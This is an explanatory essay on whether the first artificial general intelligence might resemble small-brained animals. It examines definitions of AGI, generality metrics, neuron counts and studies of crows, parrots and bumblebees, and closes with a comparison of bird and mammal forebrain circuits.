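# Which cognitive capacities early artificial general intelligence might share with small-brained animals

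## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the book defined AGI without comparing it to humans. The definition required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

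Some researchers have expected the first AGI to resemble a small animal, before any machine resembles a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, forecast robots at the level of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey. According to the animal-first hypothesis, the first general AI systems will have roughly the capacities of an animal whose brain is small in absolute terms. Such animals include insects with under a million neurons, rodents, and crows and parrots, whose brains weigh at most about 25 grams. Whether the hypothesis is true depends first on what AGI means, and then on facts about brains and engineering.

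### Human level or breadth

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, using a model that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on ability tests, and gives each ability ten points. A system that scores all 100 points is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

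A mouse cannot do well on this scale. It loses thirty points because three of the ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Both GPT models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which mice do every day. The definition also leaves out motor skill and touch, at which mice are good. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

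The other definition requires only breadth. Goertzel told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and Musser describes level as a second dimension, independent of generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues against equating general intelligence with human level from the opposite direction, using the example of a machine that cannot multiply 317 by 913 because its makers held it strictly to human level, and most people cannot do this either. On the breadth definition, a mouse is a general but weak intelligence. It finds food, avoids predators and learns its way around in barns, fields and laboratory boxes that none of its ancestors saw, though its performance at these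 tasks is unimpressive by engineering standards.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* is the best-known attempt to separate performance from generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The levels are defined by human performance, so none of them describes a mouse. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and even "Emerging", the lowest general level, corresponds to an unskilled person.

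Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, dropped the human yardstick and gave each quantity its own formula. Give every task a difficulty *h*, and let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of that difficulty at which an agent succeeds. The agent's capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

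Its spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

and its generality is 1/S. Spread is zero when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows when the agent solves hard tasks and fails easy ones.

Suppose a mouse solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none above. Then Ψ = 3, M = 4.5 and S = 0, so its generality is unlimited. A specialist that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 6 also has a capability of 3, but its M is 9 and its S is 3, so its generality is one third. A person who solves everything up to difficulty 10 is much more capable than the mouse and exactly as general. Someone who calls a mouse a weak general intelligence is claiming that it is less capable than a person but just as general.

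It is unclear whether real rodents fit this picture. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formulas to data on ten rats that had to tell a new odour from up to 72 they had already smelled. Most of the rats succeeded about equally often whatever the number, so their generality came out low. I would not conclude much about rats in general from this, because the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat, and a single memory test cannot measure breadth across the situations of a rat's life. The data do show that capability and generality can diverge in practice. On a test of completing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people tested, because they solved difficult series that followed one pattern and missed simple series that followed others.

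The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in nature, because different problems need different abilities and one ability can interfere with another. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) still use the term, defining it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, but they argue that any way of weighting these goals and environments to produce a single score is arbitrary. They also point out that apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling", and ask why apes are not the standard for AGI.

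People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists sometimes use "general intelligence" to mean the factor behind that correlation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) takes up a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to define AGI in the same way, by correlated abilities, however strong or weak those abilities are. This meaning causes trouble in the study of animals, because a species could show the correlation and still cope with few situations. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, found several non-equivalent meanings of "general intelligence" within a single article on how it evolved.

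Whether the animal-first hypothesis can be true depends on the definition of AGI. On the human-level definition it is false, because a machine with the capacities of a mouse is not an AGI. On the breadth definition it could be true, depending on what kind of breadth counts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, since they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If breadth over tasks posed in text is enough, the first AGI arrived years ago and had abilities that mice lack, such as writing sonnets. If generality is the breadth of situations an agent can learn to handle, including physical ones, the question is still worth asking, and the animal-first hypothesis makes most sense under this definition.

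Public claims about AGI often leave the term undefined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it checked the claim against five families of definition and found that it held only under the family that measures task performance.

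### Capacities and habits

A cognitive capacity is something an agent can do with information, such as remembering a place or telling two individuals apart. Researchers establish that an agent has a particular capacity by testing its performance and ruling out other ways it could have succeeded.

A rat has learned to reach food by running down an alley and turning left twice. An experimenter closes the alley and opens several new ones, one of which leads straight to the food. If the rat picks that one, it may know where the food is, but it may also have smelled the food, headed for a lamp that hung above it during training, or got lucky. So the experimenter puts the same odour at the end of every alley, removes the lamp, cleans the floor and tests many rats. If they still choose the direct alley much more often than expected by chance, the best remaining explanation is that they can find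 a new route.

A rat's capacity to find new routes is different from its usual behaviour. Rats keep to walls, sweep their whiskers back and forth, and mostly run the route they know. A rat can go months without showing the capacity, because the old route works. An AI system with no body might share this capacity if it could plan a new path through a simulated maze. An engineer could also build a robot that shares only the rat's habits, hugging walls and twitching its whiskers but unable to find another route when the alley closes.

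Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction for machines between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Their testing protocol requires tasks that isolate one ability, come in varied formats and are not accessible to the system before the test. The last condition matters a great deal for language models, because a model that has already read the solution to a maze can give the right answer without working out the route, just as a rat can find the food by smell without learning the maze.

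Equal scores can come from different processes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the odour task may not measure what working-memory tests measure in people, because rats can cope with 72 odours. A good score on one kind of test is also weak evidence of other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models beat the average person on IQ tests, which at best track some wider ability in a single species. They add that a silly error on an easy task does not prove a lack of general intelligence. Any comparison of animals with machines therefore has to examine each capacity separately, with several tests for each.

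### A short guide to the forebrain

Part of the animal-first argument concerns anatomy. In all vertebrates, including fish, the upper part of the forebrain is called the pallium. The subpallium, below it, contains much of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help an animal select actions and learn from reward.

In mammals the pallium includes the cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Mammals use the neocortex to see, hear, feel touch and control movement, and people also use it for language. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, is also part of the pallium but has a simpler layout.

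Birds and reptiles have a hippocampus but no six-layered neocortex. Their dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) does much of the work that the neocortex does in mammals. It is a thick mass of tissue that bulges into the fluid-filled cavity inside each half of the forebrain, and most of its neurons lie in clusters. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists thought the DVR of birds was an overgrown part of the basal ganglia, which fitted the view that birds act on instinct. They have since abandoned that classification, but they still disagree about whether the DVR and the neocortex are alike because both descend from one structure in a common ancestor (homology) or because similar features evolved separately (convergence).

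Insects have no pallium. A clever bee is evidence about how much a small brain can do, and no evidence at all about cortex.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody owns the animal-first hypothesis in a canonical form, but the reasoning behind it comes to this:

1. Small-brained animals have general intelligence, at a low level.
2. That intelligence comes from one learning procedure, which larger brains run on a larger scale.
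3. Cognitive capacities come in an order, from those of simple animals up to those of people.
4. Engineers will build the capacities in that order.

So the first AGI will resemble a small animal.

If premise 1 is false, a machine mouse would not be an AGI even on the breadth definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant general intelligence to apes, but a mouse is very different from an ape, and some writers would deny general intelligence to both. An online reference entry, *general intelligence*, uses the term to explain the variety of human achievement in fields for which people have no instinct, from relativity to skyscrapers. On that view, humans are far more general than chimpanzees, not merely better at the same things. *How much intelligence a small brain supports* covers the evidence on insects, rodents and birds.

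The hypothesis is of practical interest mainly because of the idea of a single learning procedure. If a human brain is roughly a mouse brain with more of everything, then whoever builds a machine mouse has done the hard part and only needs to add more computing power. But breadth could also come from many special-purpose mechanisms working side by side. Premise 1 would then be true and premise 2 false, and a machine mouse would be a poor starting point for building a machine person. One test is to compare birds and mammals, whose brains look different but whose abilities overlap. *Whether birds and mammals share a cortical circuit* covers the anatomy, and *Whether one learning procedure explains general intelligence* covers the step from wiring to learning.

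The technology writer Kevin Kelly is a well-known opponent of premise 3. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he challenges the reader to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, by intelligence, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. This is a fair objection to a single ranking of whole animals, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that some capacities depend on others, so that an animal cannot have the later ones without the earlier. The evidence on that claim is in *Navigation*, *Learning* and *Social behaviour*, and the judgement is in *Whether capacities can be put in one order*.

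Even if cognitive capacities appeared in a firm order in animals, engineers would not have to follow it, because they can start wherever data and money are plentiful. Computers could do long division decades before they could recognise a cat. Premise 4 therefore needs separate support from the history of forecasts in *Why machines were expected to pass through animal stages* and the record in *How AI systems compare with animals now*.

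A weaker claim is that early AGI, whatever its level, will share some capacities with small-brained animals. This claim does not need premises 2 to 4. It holds even if AGI is defined as human-level, since a machine that matched an educated adult would have to remember places and learn from experience, as a mouse does. But it risks being nearly trivial, because any two competent agents have something in common. To be informative, it must specify which capacities are shared and how closely the animal and the machine match when both are tested with the same controls. The three sections on navigation, learning and social behaviour cover the animals, and *How AI systems compare with animals now* covers the machines. *What follows for research priorities* covers the consequences for work on AI, brains, safety and welfare, and *What the evidence supports* gives the verdict on both claims.

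## How much intelligence a small brain supports

Premise 1 of the animal-first argument is that small-brained animals have general intelligence, at a low level. Brain weight is a poor guide to cognitive skill across distantly related groups, so a small brain doesn't necessarily lack the tissue for general intelligence. Corvids (crows, ravens, jays and their relatives) and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, and chimpanzees have brains of about 400 grams, yet the birds do about as well on a wide range of cognitive tests. Among related species, though, those with larger brains tend to have more cognitive skills. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites evidence of this in primates, whales, birds and even insects.

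### Why brain weight misleads

An elephant's brain is heavier than a person's. People often account for this by comparing brain size with body size, on the theory that a large body takes a large brain to control. By that measure, a shrew ranks first among animals. In *Neurons And Intelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects to this theory because an elephant has as many limbs as a mouse and moves them in much the same way.

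The encephalization quotient is a more refined version of the same idea. It is an animal's actual brain weight divided by the weight expected for its body, which comes from a formula such as

expected brain weight = *k* × (body weight)^0.66

where *k* is a constant that depends on the kind of animal. If one animal is eight times as heavy as another, the formula predicts a brain about four times as heavy. A quotient above 1 means that the brain is larger than predicted. The quotient ranks many species sensibly, but capuchin monkeys score higher than chimpanzees, and some birds score lower than small mammals that are much less clever.

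Counting neurons works better than weighing brains, because neurons differ in size. In most mammals other than primates, bigger brains have bigger neurons, so a brain twice as heavy has less than twice as many neurons. By Alexander's figures, elephants have about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain tissue and people about 25,000. Birds have small, tightly packed neurons, probably because a flying animal has to stay light. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, bird brains contain about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as primate brains, and up to four times as many as rodent brains. A pigeon neuron also uses only about a third as much energy as a mammal's.

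The total number of neurons can also mislead. Elephants have more neurons than people, but most are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. People have about 15 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and elephants have about 5 billion. The human cortex contains only 19% of the brain's neurons, whereas the pallium contains 62% in parrots and 78% in songbirds, the group that includes corvids. A rook and a marmoset (a small monkey) have brains of the same weight, but the rook has three times as many pallial neurons.

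Güntürkün and colleagues report that the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition across 111 bird species. That research measured cognition by innovation, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022), and innovation is only one part of intelligence. Pilot whales are hard to explain by pallial neuron counts alone, since they have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. A possible explanation, from a review by Dicke and Roth that Alexander quotes, is that how much information a brain can process also depends on how densely its neurons are packed and how fast signals travel between them, and whales rank low on both.

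### Ravens and chimpanzees

The heaviest corvid and parrot brains weigh a sixteenth as much as a chimpanzee's, but the difference in pallial neurons is smaller. A raven has about 1.2 billion and a kea (a New Zealand parrot) about 1.28 billion, while a chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion, roughly six times as many as either bird.

The gap narrows further when only associative neurons are counted. These lie between the areas that handle the senses and those that control movement, and flexible behaviour may depend on them more than on other neurons. Crows have twice as many as ostriches, which have larger brains and weigh more than 200 times as much. Crows also have about as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex, which is important for planning and self-control. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison is "not entirely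 fair", because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. Chimpanzees therefore have more in total, but how many more is unknown.

Güntürkün and colleagues propose four features as requirements for complex cognition. The first is a large number of associative neurons. The second is an area that works like the prefrontal cortex. In birds this is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), at the back of the pallium. The third is a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas. Dopamine is a signalling chemical that provides feedback about successful actions. The fourth concerns working memory, which holds information while an animal is using it. In both monkeys and crows, the neural activity behind working memory comes in short bursts, although it looks continuous when researchers average many trials. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that birds and mammals evolved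 these features separately, which would suggest that a clever brain is hard to build without them.

They call the list speculative, and the features do not guarantee a clever animal. Pigeons have an NCL with a rich dopamine supply, and even crocodiles have a tiny NCL. The clearest difference Güntürkün and colleagues report between crows and pigeons is the number of associative neurons.

The behavioural evidence is stronger. Ravens turned down a small immediate reward and took a tool or a token instead. The next day they used the tool or traded the token to get a larger reward. New Caledonian crows planned sequences of actions with several tools, keeping track of what each tool was and where it was, even when they couldn't see it.

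Another possible explanation for the raven result is that a bird that has often traded tokens for food comes to like tokens for their own sake, and takes one without planning ahead. Rössler and Auersperg describe an experiment in which parrots could choose between food and a token worth the same food. About half of the African grey parrots, and some of the blue-headed macaws, took the token. The crows' use of hidden tools is harder to explain this way.

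For premise 1, a broad range of abilities matters more than any single feat. Güntürkün and colleagues cite two reviews, one co-written by Güntürkün, that found similar cognitive abilities in primates and in corvids and parrots. One review covered eight areas of cognition and the other covered 28. On a set of tests designed for primates, ravens did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

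Some results depend heavily on the test. Parrots do badly at getting food out of a transparent cylinder, which requires going round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. When food kept piling up in front of them until they took some, grey parrots waited at most two or three seconds. But Griffin, a grey parrot who had learned that tokens stood for nuts, sometimes waited 15 minutes for the cup with more tokens. The researchers suggested that tokens made waiting easier because the nuts were out of sight.

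### Matching birds and monkeys by neuron count

If neuron count largely determines intelligence, a bird and a monkey with equal counts should be about equally intelligent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested this with two matched pairs in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019).

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Brain weight | Reports of tool use in the wild |
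| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g | Yes |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g | Yes |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g | None found |
| African grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g | None found |

Tegan McCaslin, who carried out the study, searched English-language journals for descriptions of how these animals and their closest relatives behave in the wild. McCaslin left out anything involving training or contact with people, summarised each kind of behaviour and, where possible, removed clues to whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Raters then scored the behaviours for "cognitive complexity" and judged how much each kind of behaviour revealed about intelligence.

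There were 83 raters, apparently a panel of six and 77 online workers. The panel, which included McCaslin and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, rated a longer version with eight kinds of behaviour, while the workers rated a version with four. McCaslin started with 104 workers and excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions.

Tool use largely decided the result. The online raters considered it the best evidence of intelligence, and they scored the squirrel monkey and the macaw more than 3.5 points above the grey parrot and the owl monkey, with no clear difference between the top two. On navigation and shelter, each monkey scored one point higher than its matched bird, and the owl monkey also beat the macaw, which has twice as many neurons. The birds did better on social life: the grey parrot beat the owl monkey by 0.9 points, and the macaw led the squirrel monkey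 by 0.8, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Scores for care of young did not clearly differ, though McCaslin had too little information to include the owl monkey. After weighting by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher overall, and neither birds nor monkeys had a consistent advantage. The small panel also ranked the owl monkey last.

This is weak evidence, because the main result depends on one kind of behaviour, tool use, and the raters had no reports of it in wild grey parrots. Captive grey parrots do use tools, so the lack of reports from the wild may only mean that few people have looked. Much of the information on grey parrots also came from two sources by one author. McCaslin defends the method by noting that people judge each other's intelligence moderately well (spouses' ratings correlate at 0.6 with test scores), but the study did not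 test whether people can do the same for an unfamiliar species.

The matching is also a problem because McCaslin matched the animals by neurons in the whole brain, and parrots have a larger share of theirs in the pallium. If pallial neurons are what matter, the birds should have beaten their matched monkeys, but they did so only on social life. Pallial counts may matter less than Güntürkün and colleagues think, or the survey may have been too crude to detect the difference.

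Alexander concluded from the study that bird brains perform as well as primate brains with the same number of neurons. He also suggested that if AI systems come to work as animal brains do, their abilities should grow roughly in line with computing power. But the study covered only four kinds of animal, whose neuron counts differed by a factor of two, which is too little evidence to establish how intelligence grows with neuron count, let alone how it would grow in a machine.

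### A bumblebee and a ball

Bumblebees have brains about the size of a sesame seed, with under a million neurons. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published an experiment on them in *Science*. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* compares it to work by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler more than a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

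Each bee walked in an arena about 10 centimetres wide and 3.2 centimetres high, where it could not fly. It learned that a blue ring on the floor, the "flower", held sugar water, and it got used to a small foam ball. Next, the researchers put the ball on the flower, and the bee had to push the ball off to drink. For the test, they moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. A bee could reach the flower by rolling the ball into the pit below it and climbing on top. Each bee had one attempt of up to 15 minutes.

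Prisco reports in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* that about 75% of these bees solved the problem. Bees that had encountered only the flower, or neither the flower nor the ball, did not solve it. Some of the bees that officially failed had found another way to drink, by hanging from the ceiling.

To test whether the bees were simply pushing the ball towards something blue, the researchers hid the flower behind a wall. A bee had to find the flower, return to the ball, and move it through a gap to a pit that was out of sight from the start. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees succeeded. The researchers' data files, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), describe two further versions. In one, bees had to move the ball past several barriers, and a comparison group faced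 the same barriers with no flower. In the other, bees saw which of two compartments held the flower and later had to move the ball into one of them.

### Morgan's canon

Clever-looking behaviour often has a simple cause. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and got out. It gradually learned to open the gate this way, and a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

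Many scientists read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, but simplicity can mean different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of causal reasoning in chimpanzees. Denying that they have this ability assumes fewer mental processes, but granting it may assume fewer evolutionary changes, since chimpanzees are close relatives of people. Morgan also warned that a simple explanation need not be true. The canon can also be read as a guard against seeing human traits in animals.

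The rival explanation is usually associative learning, meaning that the animal has learned that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that researchers need a reason to favour this explanation and should not assume it is true until someone disproves it. They have a good reason with bees, since many experiments have shown that bees learn by association.

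String-pulling experiments show how to tell the two explanations apart. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial flowers under a transparent table, each with a string that a bee could pull to bring the flower within reach. None of 291 untrained bees solved the task in their first five minutes. Of the 110 that had a second try, two succeeded, after moving the string by accident. With step-by-step training, 23 of 40 bees learned the task.

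Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, tested whether trained bees understand what a string is for. They let bees choose between a flower with a connected string and one whose string had a gap. Untrained bees chose at random, with 10 of 21 going first to the connected string. In one group of trained bees, 17 of 18 did. Those bees might have understood what the string was for, or they might only have remembered the lollipop shape of a flower on a string.

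The researchers therefore coiled the connected string, which changed how it looked but not how it worked. Only 11 of 20 trained bees chose it first. In another experiment, they kept bees from seeing the lollipop shape during training, and 5 of 10 chose correctly. Bees that understood how strings work should have passed both tests, so Wen and colleagues concluded that the bees were matching a remembered image.

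Crows and parrots have trouble with strings too. When New Caledonian crows could not properly see the food moving closer, none of them clearly preferred the connected string. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* explains that a bird that can imagine the effect of pulling should choose the right string without trial and error, while a bird that relies on feedback will try various things and continue with whatever brings the food closer. If Morgan's canon counts against the bees here, the same reasoning applies to the crows.

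The bees did better with the ball, moving it towards a flower they could not see, which is hard to explain by visual feedback alone. Lars Chittka, who co-authored both string studies but had no part in the ball experiment, called it "the clearest demonstration yet" that bees know what is at stake.

The bees may not have understood the problem. Bhambore said that they had never been trained to roll the ball, but they had pushed it off the flower to get sugar, so they had already learned that moving it could lead to a reward. The less experienced bees may have failed because they were afraid of an unfamiliar ball, so their failure does not show that the others understood the problem. A stronger test would offer each bee two objects, only one of which could serve as a step. Bhambore told Scientific American that the team wants to find out whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless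 one.

### Whether small brains share a level

Small-brained animals vary widely in intelligence. A raven has more than a thousand times as many neurons in its pallium as a bumblebee has in its whole brain. Even among birds, pigeons learn more slowly than corvids and parrots, need more examples to grasp an abstract rule and have more trouble applying what they have learned to something new. In *NSF Workshop Report*, Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) accept brain size as a rough guide to intelligence among close relatives but warn that it may fail between distant groups. They add that octopuses may fail some tests because the tests do not suit them, so a failure needs as much checking as a success.

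The case for premise 1 is strongest for corvids and parrots, which have done well on many kinds of test. The ball experiment is good evidence that bees can be flexible, but it tested them on only one problem, after careful preparation, so it provides little evidence about how many kinds of problem they could learn to solve. Much of the evidence on rodents concerns navigation and learning. A forecast that the first AGI will resemble a small-brained animal is therefore too vague to test until it names the animal, because an AGI with a raven's abilities would be close to an ape in many respects, while one with a bee's abilities would not.

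## Whether birds and mammals share a cortical circuit

Premise 2 of the animal-first argument is that general intelligence comes from one learning procedure. If the bird pallium and the mammalian neocortex both carry out that procedure (the shared-algorithm hypothesis), their wiring might be similar. Anatomists have found cortex-like wiring in the parts of the bird forebrain that handle the senses, but not in the part most closely tied to planning and self-control.

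### Karten and Puelles

In the 1960s, when most anatomists still linked the DVR with instinct, Harvey Karten of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mapped circuits in the pigeon brain and found that those in the DVR resembled circuits in the neocortex. In 1969, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. This view dominated the field for decades.

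The circuit has three stations. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays information from the senses. These neurons pass the signals to a second group, which combines them, and a third group sends the result out of the pallium. Neuroscientists call this a canonical circuit because the neocortex repeats it many times with little variation. Birds have one version in the DVR and another in the hyperpallium, a region at the top of the forebrain that is also called the Wulst. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, set out the usual matching:

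| Role in the circuit | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR (vision) | Bird hyperpallium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated hyperpallium |
| Combines the signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular hyperpallium |
| Sends the result out of the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical hyperpallium |

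This scheme is a simplification. For example, the DVR also includes the mesopallium, which lies above the nidopallium and also combines signals. Researchers disagree about where it fits in the scheme.

A few decades after Karten's paper, Luis Puelles of the University of Murcia compared embryos instead of adult brains. An embryo's pallium has several zones, each of which grows into particular parts of the adult brain. In mammals, the dorsal zone, at the top, grows into the neocortex. The ventral zone mostly becomes the piriform cortex, which handles smell, and part of the amygdala, which is important for emotion. In birds, the ventral zone grows into the nidopallium and arcopallium, which make up most of the DVR. Puelles concluded that the DVR and the neocortex evolved separately. On this view, the bird's counterpart of the neocortex is the hyperpallium, which also grows from the dorsal zone.

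Karten and Puelles disagreed partly because Karten compared neurons by what they connect to, while Puelles compared them by where they come from. Each camp kept collecting its own kind of evidence, so the dispute lasted for decades.

### A grid in the sensory areas

Nerve fibres in the neocortex run mainly either along the layers, parallel to the surface of the brain, or across them at right angles, linking neurons into columns. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, looked for the same arrangement across the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the DVR.

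The researchers first used three-dimensional polarised light imaging, which shows the direction of nerve fibres in thin brain slices from their effect on polarised light. In pigeons, the fibres in both the hyperpallium and the sensory DVR formed a grid, crossing mostly at right angles. The pattern resembled the one in the visual cortex of a rat, a vervet monkey and a human, although the details varied even among the mammals.

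A map of fibre directions doesn't show which neurons connect to which, so Stacho and colleagues also injected tracers, substances that neurons take up and carry along their fibres. They injected them into living birds and into brain slices kept alive in the laboratory. They used pigeons and barn owls because the two species are only distantly related, so a feature they share is probably widespread among birds.

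The tracers showed the same pattern in the DVR for vision, hearing and touch around the beak. The area that receives signals from the thalamus sends fibres to the neighbouring strip of nidopallium and to the mesopallium above, and both send fibres back. These fibres run in parallel bundles 15 to 70 micrometres across, much like cortical columns. Neurons in the strip of nidopallium also send fibres sideways, to nearby columns and to distant areas that combine the senses or control movement. The hyperpallium also has columns and layers, with more subdivisions in owls than in pigeons.

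The grid does not extend to the back of the nidopallium, which combines information from different senses. Imaging there showed a mosaic of patches whose fibres ran in different directions. Some patches had fibres at right angles, but many did not. The arcopallium, which sends out motor commands, also lacked a cortex-like grid. In mammals, by contrast, the grid extends throughout the neocortex.

In birds, the tissue most involved in planning lacks the grid found in the sensory areas, and for premise 2 this absence matters at least as much as the sensory grid. One reason to think that the neocortex runs a single procedure is that its tissue looks similar everywhere, so perhaps the areas for planning and vision do the same kind of work on different inputs. This reasoning fails in birds because the two kinds of tissue look different. The patches may still contain some repeated circuit at varying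 angles, but nobody has shown that they do.

Stacho and colleagues thought it likely that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a small version of the circuit, which both groups kept and partly modified. But the wiring in adult birds cannot establish this, because it would look the same if birds and mammals had evolved it separately.

### The bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex

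The back of the nidopallium includes the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which Güntürkün and colleagues compare to the prefrontal cortex. Besides the similarities they list, the two areas have similar inputs. When Stacho and colleagues injected a tracer into the NCL, it travelled back to neurons in the strips of nidopallium beside the input areas for vision, hearing and touch. These neurons appear to receive fibres from the input areas. The NCL, like the prefrontal cortex, therefore gets information from several senses after earlier stages have begun to process it.

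The NCL is still a different structure from the prefrontal cortex. It grows from the ventral zone of the embryo, while the prefrontal cortex grows from the dorsal zone. This fits Güntürkün and colleagues' view that the two areas evolved separately.

The NCL also stands out in a map of the whole forebrain. In 2013, Murray Shanahan, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues used earlier tracing studies to build a large-scale wiring diagram, or connectome, of the pigeon forebrain. They analysed it with graph theory, the mathematics of networks, treating each region as a point and each known pathway as a link. The pigeon network resembled those of mammals in three ways. It consisted of modules, groups of regions with many links to each other and fewer to other regions. It was a "small world", in which a signal can get from any region to any other in a few steps. And it had a core of highly connected hubs,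 which included the hippocampus and areas that work like the prefrontal cortex.

The small-world property is weak evidence for a shared procedure, because power grids and the nervous system of a tiny worm have it too. The hubs are more informative, since they include regions with similar functions in birds and mammals. But this kind of network treats each region as a single point, so it cannot show whether the circuits inside a pigeon's NCL resemble those inside a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

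### Similar circuits from different cells

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell. They were not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno of the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience led one and jointly supervised another, and Ioannis Sarropoulos worked on both that second study and the third. But each study used different methods, and their results agreed on the main points.

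In a study led by García-Moreno, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tested whether the circuits develop in the same way. They injected different embryos at early, middle and late stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their new DNA, which marks the neurons that form around that time. They later checked where the marked neurons had settled to work out the order in which each circuit's neurons form.

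In mice, the neurons that send signals out of the cortex form first, and those that combine signals form last. In the DVR of chicks, the earliest neurons become the ones that receive signals from the thalamus. The hyperpallium follows neither order. Most of its neurons form in the middle and late stages, and when a neuron forms doesn't predict which station it will join. Although the hyperpallium and the neocortex both grow from the dorsal zone, this counts against the idea that the hyperpallium is simply a neocortex without layers.

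In geckos, the dorsal cortex, a thin layered region at the top of the forebrain, seemed to develop in the same order as the mouse neocortex, and the DVR in the same order as the chick DVR. The gecko result is tentative because it rests on eight embryos and the researchers ran no statistical tests on them. The chick experiments used five to nine birds for each comparison.

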